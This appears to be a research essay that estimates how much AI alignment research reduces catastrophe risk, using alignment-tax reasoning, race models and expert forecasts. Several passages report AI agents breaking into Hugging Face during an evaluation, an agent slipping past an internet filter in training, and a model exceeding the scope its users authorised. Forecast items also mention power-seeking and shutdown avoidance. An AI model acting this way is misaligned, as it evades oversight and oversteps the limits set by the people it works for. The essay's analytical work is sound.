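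The comparison between the two plans is also less reliable than the table suggests, because Hamamoto takes Greenblatt's figure for Plan C from the text of the scenario and his figure for Plan D from a supplement that compares the plans. Hamamoto reports Lifland's estimate of the risk as about 50% in the scenario and 60% in the supplement. If Greenblatt's answers differ as much between the two documents, his estimate for Plan C would be 30% in the supplement, and moving a percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan C would be worth 15 basis points instead of 25.

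A slower plan brings both more willingness to use existing methods and more time to find new ones, so the gap between plans doesn't measure the value of adoption alone. Lifland's supplement allows 200 safety-researcher-years under Plan D and a million under Plan A. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time but that the current path doesn't provide it. If he is right, most of the benefit of political will comes from the research it allows.

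In a world like Plan D, where a company spends about 1% of its resources on safety, lowering a method's alignment tax can matter more than discovering the method. Suppose a new method cuts the risk by a relative 1% wherever developers use it but takes 5% of a company's resources. The company in Plan D won't use it, so the method helps only under Plan C and removes 8 basis points of risk by Greenblatt's numbers. Lowering its tax below 1% makes it usable under Plan D and removes another 27 basis points, more than three-quarters of the total. By Lifland's numbers, the method removes 24 basis points before the tax falls and another 45 after.

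### What developers have paid so far

Developers' actual decisions give some information about W, the largest tax they would accept. A developer that accepts a tax has a W at least that large at that moment, and one that refuses has a smaller W. Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns delays.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's commitments on handling dangerous capabilities, used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

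This change makes Anthropic's willingness to pay depend on its lead. A one-month pause uses up a twelfth of a twelve-month lead but all of a one-month lead. A modeller who gives W a fixed distribution will therefore be too optimistic about close races. But the change is a statement about future conduct and concerns one very large tax, a halt to development, so it doesn't show that Anthropic would refuse a method with a 5% tax. Six months later, the company did accept a delay. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

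OpenAI made a more visible sacrifice after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares the company's latest models for deployment, and a hold on its largest planned training run until 28 August. So a leading company will accept a delay of some weeks after a public failure. However, Plan C requires the leading company to slow down by at least a month without regulation, so two weeks is closer to Plan D. It is also hard to tell how much of the delay came from concern about misalignment rather than about lawsuits, reputation and regulators.

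In September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), announced that it was pausing all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The alignment tax is larger than in the August pause because this pause has no fixed end and covers more of the company's work, though its final size depends on how long the pause lasts.

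OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within the scope its users authorised (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Giving up a flagship release is probably the most expensive of these decisions, and it is the best evidence that a developer will act on a bad test result without a law forcing it to. However, OpenAI could measure this defect, and business customers would have disliked it for ordinary reasons. The decision is weak evidence of what a company would do if a model passed every test and only a theoretical argument suggested that it was misaligned. OpenAI was also still selling GPT-6 Astra, so waiting cost it only the extra revenue that the newer model would have brought in.

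Meta acted similarly. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg cited the delay while implying that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. A company can choose to accept an alignment tax when a specific problem appears and still oppose an industry-wide one.

Other developers have asked for a common limit. Hamamoto lists an open letter from late July in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed itself to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026).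 Embedding evaluators burdens a company less than a pause would. The pledges show agreement on a small alignment tax and a stated wish for a larger one, as one would expect if the tax each company will accept depends on what the others accept.

Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press headline, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), describes it fairly. The accord does little to deter unsafe development, because a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

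A binding rule could impose the same tax on every US developer. In August the AI Futures Project suggested several options for regulating US companies, including a minimum share of computing power for transparent safety work, perhaps 25%. That is far above the 10% Leike feared, but customers could not avoid it by switching between US developers. Foreign developers would still have an advantage, though the group argued that slower American progress would slow Chinese companies too, since they would have weaker models to imitate and fewer algorithms to steal. If that is right, the tax that matters for adoption is much smaller than 25%, but nobody has measured how much smaller.

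## How safety research could raise the risk

A safety project can increase risk, which is why the general identity ends by subtracting harm. The estimates so far leave out this possibility and treat a project as useless at worst. A project might make AI more capable or profitable, so that dangerous systems arrive sooner. It might convince a developer that an unsafe system is safe. Developers might also respond to the extra safety by taking more risk.

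### Methods that make AI more useful

The standard example is training on human feedback, where people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind people prefer. Researchers who worried about misalignment helped develop the technique, and it made models much easier to sell. OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, which evaluators preferred to a far larger model, and for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

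This is good evidence that the technique made AI more valuable, but it doesn't show how much sooner dangerous systems will arrive. Paul Christiano, who worked on the technique at OpenAI, argued in 2023 that the effect was small because training models to imitate good human answers worked nearly as well at the time. He also argued that the more valuable human feedback became, the more certain it was that companies would have used it anyway. Alignment work also delayed releases in the short run, by the months that Leike counted as its time tax.

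Christiano had a stake in the answer, but his point that companies would have adopted human feedback anyway seems right for such a profitable method. The same reasoning applies to the benefits. If companies would have adopted the method a year later without the safety researchers, those researchers can claim only a year's worth of whatever safety it brought.

In the logarithmic model, the growing field removes 33 basis points of risk a year, so a project that removes 1 basis point does net harm if it brings dangerous systems forward by more than about 11 days. This estimate leaves out other things the world might do with the time, such as passing laws. It also leaves out a possible benefit that the safety organisation Redwood Research describes in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. A reasonable developer with diminishing returns to usefulness will give up more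 usefulness for safety as its systems improve.

Helping the most careful developers to compete does not reliably solve this problem. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modelled subsidies for the computing power of safety-conscious developers. They found that the subsidies reliably promoted safety only if those developers cared much more about it than their competitors did.

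### False assurance

Suppose a system has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and a test catches 60% of misaligned systems and passes every aligned one. A developer that deploys any system that passes has an 8% chance of deploying a misaligned one. If the developer would certainly have deployed without the test, the test cuts the risk from 20% to 8%. But if it had only a 30% chance of deploying without the test, the test raises the risk from 6% to 8%.

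In this example, a test raises the risk whenever the share of misaligned systems it misses exceeds the chance that the developer would have deployed without it. This can happen even when the developer understands the test. After a pass, the developer might correctly put the chance of misalignment at 9% and accept that risk. Misunderstanding the test makes things worse, because a developer who wrongly believes it catches 95% of misaligned systems will put the chance at about 1%.

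A weak test therefore helps when a developer is reckless, but it can do harm when a developer is cautious or when a government permits deployment only after a pass. OpenAI shelved its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results. It is harder to find out how often a pass has given false reassurance. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is limited evidence that these measures are effective in the long term.

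### Safety gains that developers spend on speed

People sometimes take more risk when an activity becomes safer, which economists call risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* gives the examples of seat belts and bicycle helmets, where this effect usually reduces the safety benefit without eliminating it. The group, which builds tools for studying AI competition, thinks competition makes compensation worse. If every company learned a cheap new way to align its systems, the systems they deploy a few years later might be as risky as before.

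OpenAI's September pause is a mild example of this, because a researcher who produces the missing safeguards sooner also shortens the pause.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus s wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

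Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and each win that it takes from a rival is worth s × e. The cut also costs it ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

s = µ / (e × n)

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80%.

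Safety research could enter this model in two ways. It could halve the performance a team gives up for each unit of safety, which has the same effect as doubling µ and cuts the two teams' risk from 50% to zero. Or it could give every team 0.2 units of safety with no loss of performance. The formula still sets each team's total safety at 0.5, so each team cuts its own precautions from 0.5 to 0.3 and the risk stays at 50%. This second kind of research lowers the risk only if it provides more than 0.5 units, at which point the teams have no precautions left to cut. With 0.7 units, the risk falls to 30%.

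Modeling Cooperation finds a similar pattern in a later model by Trager and co-authors. Small safety improvements can have no benefit until companies reach a level of performance beyond which further gains are prohibitively expensive. Companies that care little about safety may already be at that level, so safety research may help most at those companies.

Extra risk-taking can also more than cancel the benefit of safety research. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models two states racing for a strategic advantage from a new technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Each state may also learn more about the technology, and a state that fully masters it wins without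 risk.

The table covers two states tied one step short of mastery, with inputs from the low-enmity example in that study. Losing is 30% as bad as a disaster. Each use of the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster.

| Chance of disaster per use of the powerful version | Version both states use | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | weaker | 8.7% |
| 20% | powerful | 21.0% |
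| 15% | powerful | 15.8% |
| 8% | powerful | 8.4% |

Each state switches to the powerful version when that version's danger falls below about 21%, because the better chance of winning then matters more to the state than the extra chance of disaster. A safety improvement that crosses this threshold raises the total risk unless it also brings the danger below about 8.3%, where neither state is worse off with the powerful version than with the weaker one.

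This result depends on the rivals having held back before the improvement. Stafford and colleagues assume that the states settle on the least dangerous behaviour that suits them both. At 25%, there is also an equilibrium where both use the powerful version, because neither wants to be cautious alone. The chance of disaster is then 26%, and the improvement to 20% lowers it to 21%. Higher enmity raises the overall risk but makes safety research more likely to reduce it, because bitter rivals hold back less to begin with.

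Safety research can raise total risk even when a rival's progress doesn't affect a firm's decision about how far to scale. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can permanently stop scaling their technology, which ends the danger. In a simple case of the model, a firm stops when the hazard of going further equals the proportional growth in profit. Suppose that profit grows at a rate of 20% per unit of scale and that the hazard is 0.1 times the scale. The firms stop at a scale of 2, after an 18% chance of disaster. If research halves the hazard at every scale, they continue to a scale of 4, and the chance of disaster rises to 33%. Research lowers the total risk instead if the growth rate of profit falls faster than in inverse proportion to scale, because the firms then have little reason to scale much further.

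The kind of research matters as well. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms and a safe level of capability that rises at speed g, where 1 is the firms' top speed. A firm above that level exposes both to disaster at a rate λ. Profit grows at rate α with a firm's own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If λ is constant, the firms can keep to the safe level only when

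λ ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. At a λ of 0.6, the firms can keep to the safe level and run no risk, though they might also race. Research that lowers λ to 0.4 makes this restraint unsustainable. If the firms then race, they face a 55% chance of disaster within two units of time. But if research also raises g to 0.7, the threshold falls to 0.3 and restraint is possible again. In this model, research can raise the risk by making it less dangerous to exceed the safe level, but research that raises the safe level faster makes restraint easier.

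The models have conflicting implications for research that measures capabilities. In Armstrong and colleagues' two-team example, telling every team how capable all the teams are raises the risk from 50% to 67%. By contrast, Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems for a while.

### Reasons to expect a small effect

Many people who study these models don't think the models justify stopping safety research. In Modeling Cooperation's model, total risk rises only under two restrictive assumptions, one about how the safety improvement scales and one about how the race picks a winner. Modeling Cooperation calls that outcome "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Partial compensation needs weaker assumptions and is the more realistic worry.

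The effect of safety work also depends on when it arrives. *Notes on risk compensation* describes a game in which a lab first chooses its capabilities and its own safety work, and outsiders then add more safety work. The lab doesn't compensate, because it has already made its choice. Real labs can respond later, but safety work that arrives shortly before deployment, or that a lab doesn't expect, should lose less of its value to compensation. One reply to the post argues that much technical safety work also gives developers a shared understanding of the risk. A race is most dangerous when the developer who sees the least danger presses ahead, so this work could help even where compensation would otherwise exceed 100%.

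Safety work can reduce risk even if the race continues. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs with a 75% chance of catastrophe, an illustrative figure from the AI Futures Project. In the model, requiring every lab to devote 25% of its computing to safety lowers the chance to 53.6%, while a common limit on the computing labs devote to capability research lowers it to 4.1%.

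There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players' unsafe choices depended on what their opponents did and on their own position in the race. If developers behave similarly, a change in the level of danger may affect their choices less than the models assume. The findings are exploratory, and a player in an experiment risks much less than a developer.

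Developers might also be able to trade safety knowledge for restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards for winning are high, it works only for certain gaps between the rivals.

### What backfire does to an estimate

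If a project has a 70% chance of lowering the risk by 1 basis point and a 30% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected reduction is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 basis points. Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model uses these odds by default for projects that have any effect. A modeller who ignores the chance of backfire and counts the full 1 basis point overstates the project's value by a factor of 2.5.

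| Chance that the project helps | Reduction if it helps | Increase if it backfires | Expected reduction in basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 60% | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 70% | 1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 60% | 1 | 2 | −0.2 |
| 70% | 1 | 3 | −0.2 |

Lowering the chance of helping from 70% to 60% does not turn the expected benefit into a net harm, and neither does doubling the harm, but the two changes together do. In general, the project does net harm when the ratio of harm to benefit exceeds the odds that it helps, here 7 to 3. Nobody has measured any of these inputs well enough to tell 60% from 70%. An estimate of 0.4 basis points should therefore include the size of harm at which it falls to zero, which is 2.3 basis points.

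Funding many projects makes them less likely to raise the risk overall only if their errors are independent. With ten such projects, there is about a 5% chance that together they raise the risk if each project's effect is independent of the others. That chance is 30% if whether they all raise or lower the risk depends on one fact, such as whether leading developers respond to added safety by taking more risks. The expected reduction is 4 basis points in both cases.

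Because all ten projects depend on the same fact, that fact is worth studying. A funder who learned it in advance would cancel all ten if it meant they would raise the risk, which would increase the expected reduction from 4 basis points to 7. At these odds, learning the fact would be worth as much as seven or eight more such projects.

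## How forecasters' estimates change when alignment succeeds or fails

Instead of estimating each step between research and a lower risk, a modeller can use people's forecasts of catastrophe if alignment succeeds and if it fails. Then

Reduction in risk = added chance of success × (risk if alignment fails − risk if alignment succeeds)

If the risk is 20% after failure and 5% after success, a project that raises the chance of success by 1 percentage point lowers the total risk by 0.15 percentage points, or 15 basis points. The difference between the two risks replaces four terms of the general identity: the baseline risk, the share addressed, adoption and effectiveness. This calculation assumes that success causes the whole difference, but success may also be a sign that the world was safer to begin with.

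Two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute provide numbers for this formula. Forecasters gave most of them in 2023, when GPT-4 was new.

### The conditional trees study

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for events that would change people's minds about AI risk. A conditional tree is a diagram that shows how much more or less likely each event makes some final outcome. Here the outcome was human extinction caused by AI by 2100, with extinction defined as a world population below 5,000. This is narrower than Carlsmith's definition of catastrophe, because a takeover that left most people alive would not count as extinction.

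The project ran from May 2022 to October 2023. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the probability of extinction, named events that would change that estimate, and gave a new estimate assuming each event happened. The events had to have at least a 10% chance of happening. The researchers found the experts through their own networks and their funder, Open Philanthropy, and 13 of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10%, so the group doesn't represent AI experts in general.

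Staff turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions with criteria for settling them. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and five people who knew the experts' views well stood in for the experts. This round left 13 questions for a longer survey, including two popular ones from forecasting platforms. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of these. Eleven experts answered random subsets of three or six, so each question has only four to six expert answers.

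On average, the experts in this survey put the probability of extinction from AI at 16.8% and the superforecasters put it at 0.25%.

### Relative risk and value of information

Relative risk is a person's forecast of extinction if an event happens, divided by their forecast without that condition. If someone's forecast is 10% and would rise to 15% if the event happened, the relative risk is 1.5. The study's figure for a group is the average of its members' ratios.

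Relative risk ignores how likely the event is. Value of information takes that into account by measuring how much a person expects to change their forecast on learning whether the event happened. If p is the current forecast and c is the event,

Value of information = P(c) × D(risk if c happens) + P(not c) × D(risk if c doesn't happen)

where D measures how far a new forecast q is from p:

D(q) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

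If a forecaster gives extinction a probability of p, their uncertainty about it is −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p). This is the most they could expect to learn, because finding out whether extinction will happen would remove all of that uncertainty. McCaslin and colleagues divide the information expected from a question's answer by this maximum, so the result is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average.

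In an invented example, an expert starts with a forecast of 30% and thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening. If the forecast would rise to 50% after the event and fall to 10% without it, learning whether the event happens is worth 17% of the maximum. If the event has only a 1% chance but would still raise the forecast to 50%, learning this is worth about 0.14%, because the expert will almost certainly learn that the event didn't happen.

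### What the experts and superforecasters answered

The experts' most informative question was "No aligned AGI", an event that happens if no AI system meets two sets of criteria by 2070. To meet the first set, a system has to answer hard questions in many subjects and program well. To meet the second, it has to do well on the best available alignment tests, and surveys have to find that experts believe it is aligned.

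The table includes three other events related to misalignment. "Heavy investment, weak safety" means spending on computing is high, experts agree that alignment is very difficult, and politicians give too little attention to AI safety.

| Event | By | Experts: probability | Experts: relative risk | Experts: share of maximum information | Superforecasters: probability | Superforecasters: relative risk | Superforecasters: share of maximum information |
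|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aligned AGI | 2070 | 46% | 1.5 | 14.7% | 34% | 0.8 | 0.37% |
| Heavy investment, weak safety | 2070 | 19% | 4.2 | 10.2% | 38% | 1.3 | 0.54% |
| Developers shut down an AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 54% | 1.4 | 3.0% | 38% | 2.4 | 1.6% |
| Developers or experts conclude that a leading company's AI acted deceptively | 2030 | 66% | 1.1 | 0.85% | 32% | 3.2 | 0.98% |

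The samples are too small to rank these questions reliably. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference in informativeness between any two questions in either group. The comparison closest to significance was between "No aligned AGI" and a question about failing institutions (p = 0.638). But when the researchers resampled the experts' answers, "No aligned AGI" was more informative than the other questions 95% of the time, and no single expert gave an extreme relative risk for it.

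The researchers chose the question partly because the filtering round suggested it would affect the disagreement between the two groups more than other questions would. Its high rank among experts and middling rank among superforecasters are therefore less surprising than they would be for a randomly chosen question.

The experts expected to learn much more from events after 2030 than from earlier ones. Questions about the later events averaged 5.9% of the maximum information, compared with 0.63% for the earlier ones (p = 0.043). A few years of observation are therefore unlikely to settle the value of alignment research.

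### From relative risk to basis points

The experts' baseline of 16.8% and relative risk of 1.5 imply a 25% risk of extinction if there is no aligned AGI by 2070. They gave that a 46% chance, so the risk if aligned AGI does exist must be

(16.8% − 0.46 × 25%) / 0.54 ≈ 10%

Forecasters' estimates of catastrophe risk are about 15 percentage points lower if AGI is aligned than if it is not. If alignment causes this difference, raising the chance of aligned AGI by 0.1 percentage points lowers the risk by about 1.5 basis points, or 150 microdooms.

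Raising this probability by 0.1 points is much harder than raising the chance that researchers find a method, because a developer also has to adopt the method, and the resulting system has to work and persuade experts. The general identity counts adoption separately, but this event already includes it, so multiplying the 1.5 basis points by an adoption probability would count adoption twice.

Multiplying group averages in this way is only illustrative, because the baseline comes from all eleven experts and the relative risk from the six who answered this question. Even with identical samples, the averages would hide which experts change their estimates more. Suppose two experts initially put the risk of catastrophe at 30% and 4%, and each gives aligned AGI a 50% chance. If the relative risk is 1.67 for the more worried expert and 1.2 for the other, raising the chance of aligned AGI by 0.1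 percentage points lowers their risk estimates by 2.1 basis points on average. If the experts swap their relative risks, the average reduction is 0.9 basis points. The group averages give 1.5 in both cases.

For some questions, the same method gives an impossible answer. One question described AI systems shutting many people out of their bank accounts, elections, travel, jobs or housing by 2030. The superforecasters gave this a 16% chance and an average relative risk of 13.4. Multiplying these numbers makes the event and extinction together about twice as likely as extinction overall. The average relative risk is so high because one superforecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance and said it would raise their forecast of extinction a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%. That person's answers are consistent with each other, but they can't be combined with the rest of the group's.

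### Why the superforecasters' sign is reversed

The superforecasters' estimates imply a 0.20% risk of extinction without aligned AGI and a 0.28% risk with it. Taken literally, these estimates mean that raising the chance of aligned AGI by 0.1 percentage points would increase the risk by about 0.8 microdooms.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that these forecasters took the absence of aligned AGI by 2070 as an indication that there would be no AGI at all. The question groups worlds without AGI, which are presumably safe from it, with worlds where the only AGI is misaligned. The reversed sign is therefore not evidence that the superforecasters think alignment is harmful.

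A made-up split shows how much this matters. Suppose the superforecasters' 34% consists of a 24% chance of no AGI, with a risk of 0.05%, and a 10% chance that only misaligned AGI exists. The risk with misaligned AGI must then be 0.56%, twice the 0.28% with aligned AGI. Moving 0.1 points of probability from misaligned to aligned AGI would lower the risk by 2.8 microdooms, whereas the estimates from the original question imply that more alignment success raises the risk.

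The same problem affects the experts' 1.5 basis points. Suppose their 46% chance of no aligned AGI includes a 10% chance of no AGI at all, with a risk of 1%. The risk with only misaligned AGI is then 32%, and shifting 0.1 percentage points of probability from that case to aligned AGI removes 2.2 basis points of risk. But if a project instead leads to aligned AGI in worlds that would have had no AGI, each 0.1 points adds 0.9 basis points of risk. Surveyors who want to value alignment research should ask forecasters how likely aligned AGI is if somebody builds AGI.

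The superforecasters also rated "Superalignment success", a popular question on the platforms Metaculus and Manifold about OpenAI's 2023 plan to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The question scored 0.28% of the maximum information, the highest of the ten platform questions but far below the 6.3% for a scenario where AI kills over a million people and the world responds badly.

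A forecast can have a score of 0.28% even if success would change it by a large proportion, and the score doesn't show the direction of the change. For instance, someone who starts at 0.25% and gives success a 10% chance would get that score if success led them to cut their forecast by a little more than half. The absolute reduction would still be tiny because the baseline is so low.

That baseline changed when seven of the superforecasters answered a follow-up survey in early 2024. Their average risk estimate was 0.94%, compared with the group's 0.25% in July 2023. Two people caused the change by raising their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers couldn't tell whether events or working through scenarios had changed their minds.

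### The adversarial collaboration

In the institute's other study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to find out why informed people disagree so much. They brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by Open Philanthropy. Participants debated online and on moderated calls, and suggested events that could happen by 2030 and would change their forecasts.

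The two groups forecast the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them gave the policy response to AI as the reason. By the end, both sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain much of the gap.

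The researchers collected about 250 ideas and turned the best into 33 questions, on which participants spent ten minutes each. They then asked four more carefully worded questions that took about an hour each. The table gives medians for some of the questions that matter most for alignment, with a pause in AI development for comparison. The researchers used each person's other answers to calculate the risk if an event doesn't happen.

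| Event by 2030 | Concerned: probability | Concerned: risk if it happens | Concerned: risk if not | Sceptics: probability | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Sceptics: risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 23.8% | 5% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| A capable language model that provably never describes violence | 10% | 8% | 23.8% | 5% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Leading alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
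| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| Developers try to disable a system that seeks power | 30% | 30% | 17.8% | 5% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| An enforced international pause of at least six months | 5% | 9% | 21.8% | 3% | 0.09% | 0.10% |

The alignment question described an in-principle solution that "most people who thought about this carefully agree should work". A panel chosen by the concerned group would decide whether one existed. The group's median forecast of catastrophe falls by more than 90% if a solution exists, the largest reduction among these questions. If the link is causal, raising the probability of a solution by 0.1 percentage points would lower that forecast by about 2.2 basis points, compared with 1.3 for a similar increase in the probability of a six-month pause.

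The hypothetical project used to illustrate the general identity was far less effective. Raising its chance of success by 0.1 percentage points reduced risk by only about 0.01 basis points, because the example assumed that success would remove 1.25% of the baseline risk. The concerned group was considering a solution to the whole alignment problem rather than a single method. They must also have expected developers to use that solution, or thought that a world able to find one by 2030 would be safe for other reasons.

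The sceptics' median forecast didn't change. Many doubted that an AI would want to kill everyone or be able to, and they thought humans would probably solve alignment anyway. They also expected AI to take much longer to become dangerous, so the lack of a solution in 2030 would not alarm them. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

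Estimates that stop at 2100 may leave out much of the value that sceptics would put on alignment research. The sceptics' final median risk before 2100 was 0.12%, so all additional research could lower it by at most 0.12 percentage points. Over the next thousand years, however, their median probability of a very bad outcome from AI was 30%, close to the concerned group's 40%. These outcomes were extinction, a halving of the population, or very low human wellbeing, including cases caused by deliberate misuse.

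### Evidence that would bring the two sides closer

Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how much each answer was expected to narrow or widen the gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant, which they call the value of discrimination. Of the events resolved by 2030, the one that would bring the most pairs closer was the finding by ARC Evals (now METR) or a similar group about AI replicating and avoiding shutdown.

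Learning whether evaluators find anything by the end of 2030 would shrink the median pair's gap of 22.7 percentage points by about 1.2 points, or 5%. Most of that comes from the concerned participant becoming less worried if evaluators find nothing. The sceptics' median would rise tenfold after a positive finding, but they gave such a finding only a 1% chance.

The concerned group disagreed about how to interpret a positive finding, which matters for the value of better evaluations. Some thought it would mean that dangerous systems were coming sooner. Others thought it would show that evaluators could catch the problem in time, which would make them less worried. The group's median forecast after a positive finding was 25%, the same as before, so the median hides this disagreement.

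The question expected to widen the gap between the two sides most was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their estimate of existential risk had halved. One concerned participant, who put the risk at 30%, gave this a 20% chance and would move to 15% if it happened and about 34% if it didn't. One sceptic, who put the risk at 0.0000001%, gave it a 1% chance and would keep the same risk estimate either way. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two probabilities into a single estimate, about 5% here. The expected gap between these two people then widens by about 3 percentage points, because the researchers will probably not report a halving, which would lead the concerned participant to raise their estimate.

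The same question shows why a large difference between conditional forecasts isn't enough to justify a project. The concerned group's risk estimate is 26 points lower if those researchers change their minds, so this event looks even more valuable than solving alignment, but persuading three people to announce lower numbers would not make anyone safer.

One event in the table, an attempt to disable a system that seeks power, may already be close to happening, since OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent got past its internet filter. Whether the pause counts depends on the question's criteria, since a company can pause a system without meaning to disable it. In 2023, the sceptics gave such an attempt a 5% chance by 2030, and it would have raised their median forecast to only 0.20%.

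### How stable the answers are

The researchers asked two of the questions twice, once for a ten-minute answer and later, in a more carefully worded version, for an hour's work. These are the concerned group's medians:

| Question | Version | Probability | Risk if it happens | Risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find dangerous capabilities | ten minutes | 40% | 20% | 12% |
| | one hour | 25% | 25% | 22.8% |
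| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two incidents | ten minutes | 9% | 37% | 23.3% |
| | one hour | 5% | 17% | 23.4% |

Two deadly incidents would have made the concerned group much more worried in the ten-minute version but less worried in the longer one, so a modeller's conclusion about the risk after such a disaster would depend on the version they used. The wording explains part of the difference, but some of it may come from the extra time. The alignment solution, the violence-free language model and the researchers' change of mind only have ten-minute answers, so the estimate of 2.2 basis points could also change a lot with a longer version.

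A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the conditional trees study was surprised that the experts would become more worried after an early disaster, since it could also push governments and companies to act. The institute stressed in reply that only four to six experts had answered each question. It also suggested that AI systems shutting people out of ordinary life might not prompt the useful response that deaths would. As support, it cited the concerned group's lower forecast after deadly incidents, but the ten-minute answers show the opposite.

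The two studies aren't independent evidence either. All eight superforecasters in the conditional trees survey had taken part in the adversarial collaboration, and the institute says that the survey's experts overlapped substantially with the concerned group. The estimates of 1.5 and 2.2 basis points are close partly because many of the same people gave them.

### Asking about the research itself

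None of these questions directly measures how much research lowers the risk, but an older survey came closer. In 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked people working on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity didn't do enough technical AI safety research.

This wording has an advantage over a conditional forecast because respondents have to judge for themselves whether a lack of research would be the cause. Someone who answers 20% thinks that enough research would remove 20 percentage points of risk. To estimate what the next researcher would add, a modeller still needs a returns curve and a figure for how much research is enough. If returns are logarithmic and enough means growing from 1,100 people to 100,000, the next person averts about 40 microdooms. If enough means 10,000 people, the next person averts about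 80.

The conditional trees interviews produced a question that is even closer to what these models are meant to estimate. One interviewee wanted to know whether the alignment research agendas of 2022 would have made only minimal progress by 2030. The researchers proposed asking the leaders of six organisations in 2030, including Anthropic, MIRI and Redwood Research, to estimate the percentage by which research from 2022 to 2030 had lowered the chance that someone builds misaligned transformative AI before 2100. A median answer of 10% or less would count as minimal progress, as long as none of the organisations had won a top prize at a major machine-learning conference.

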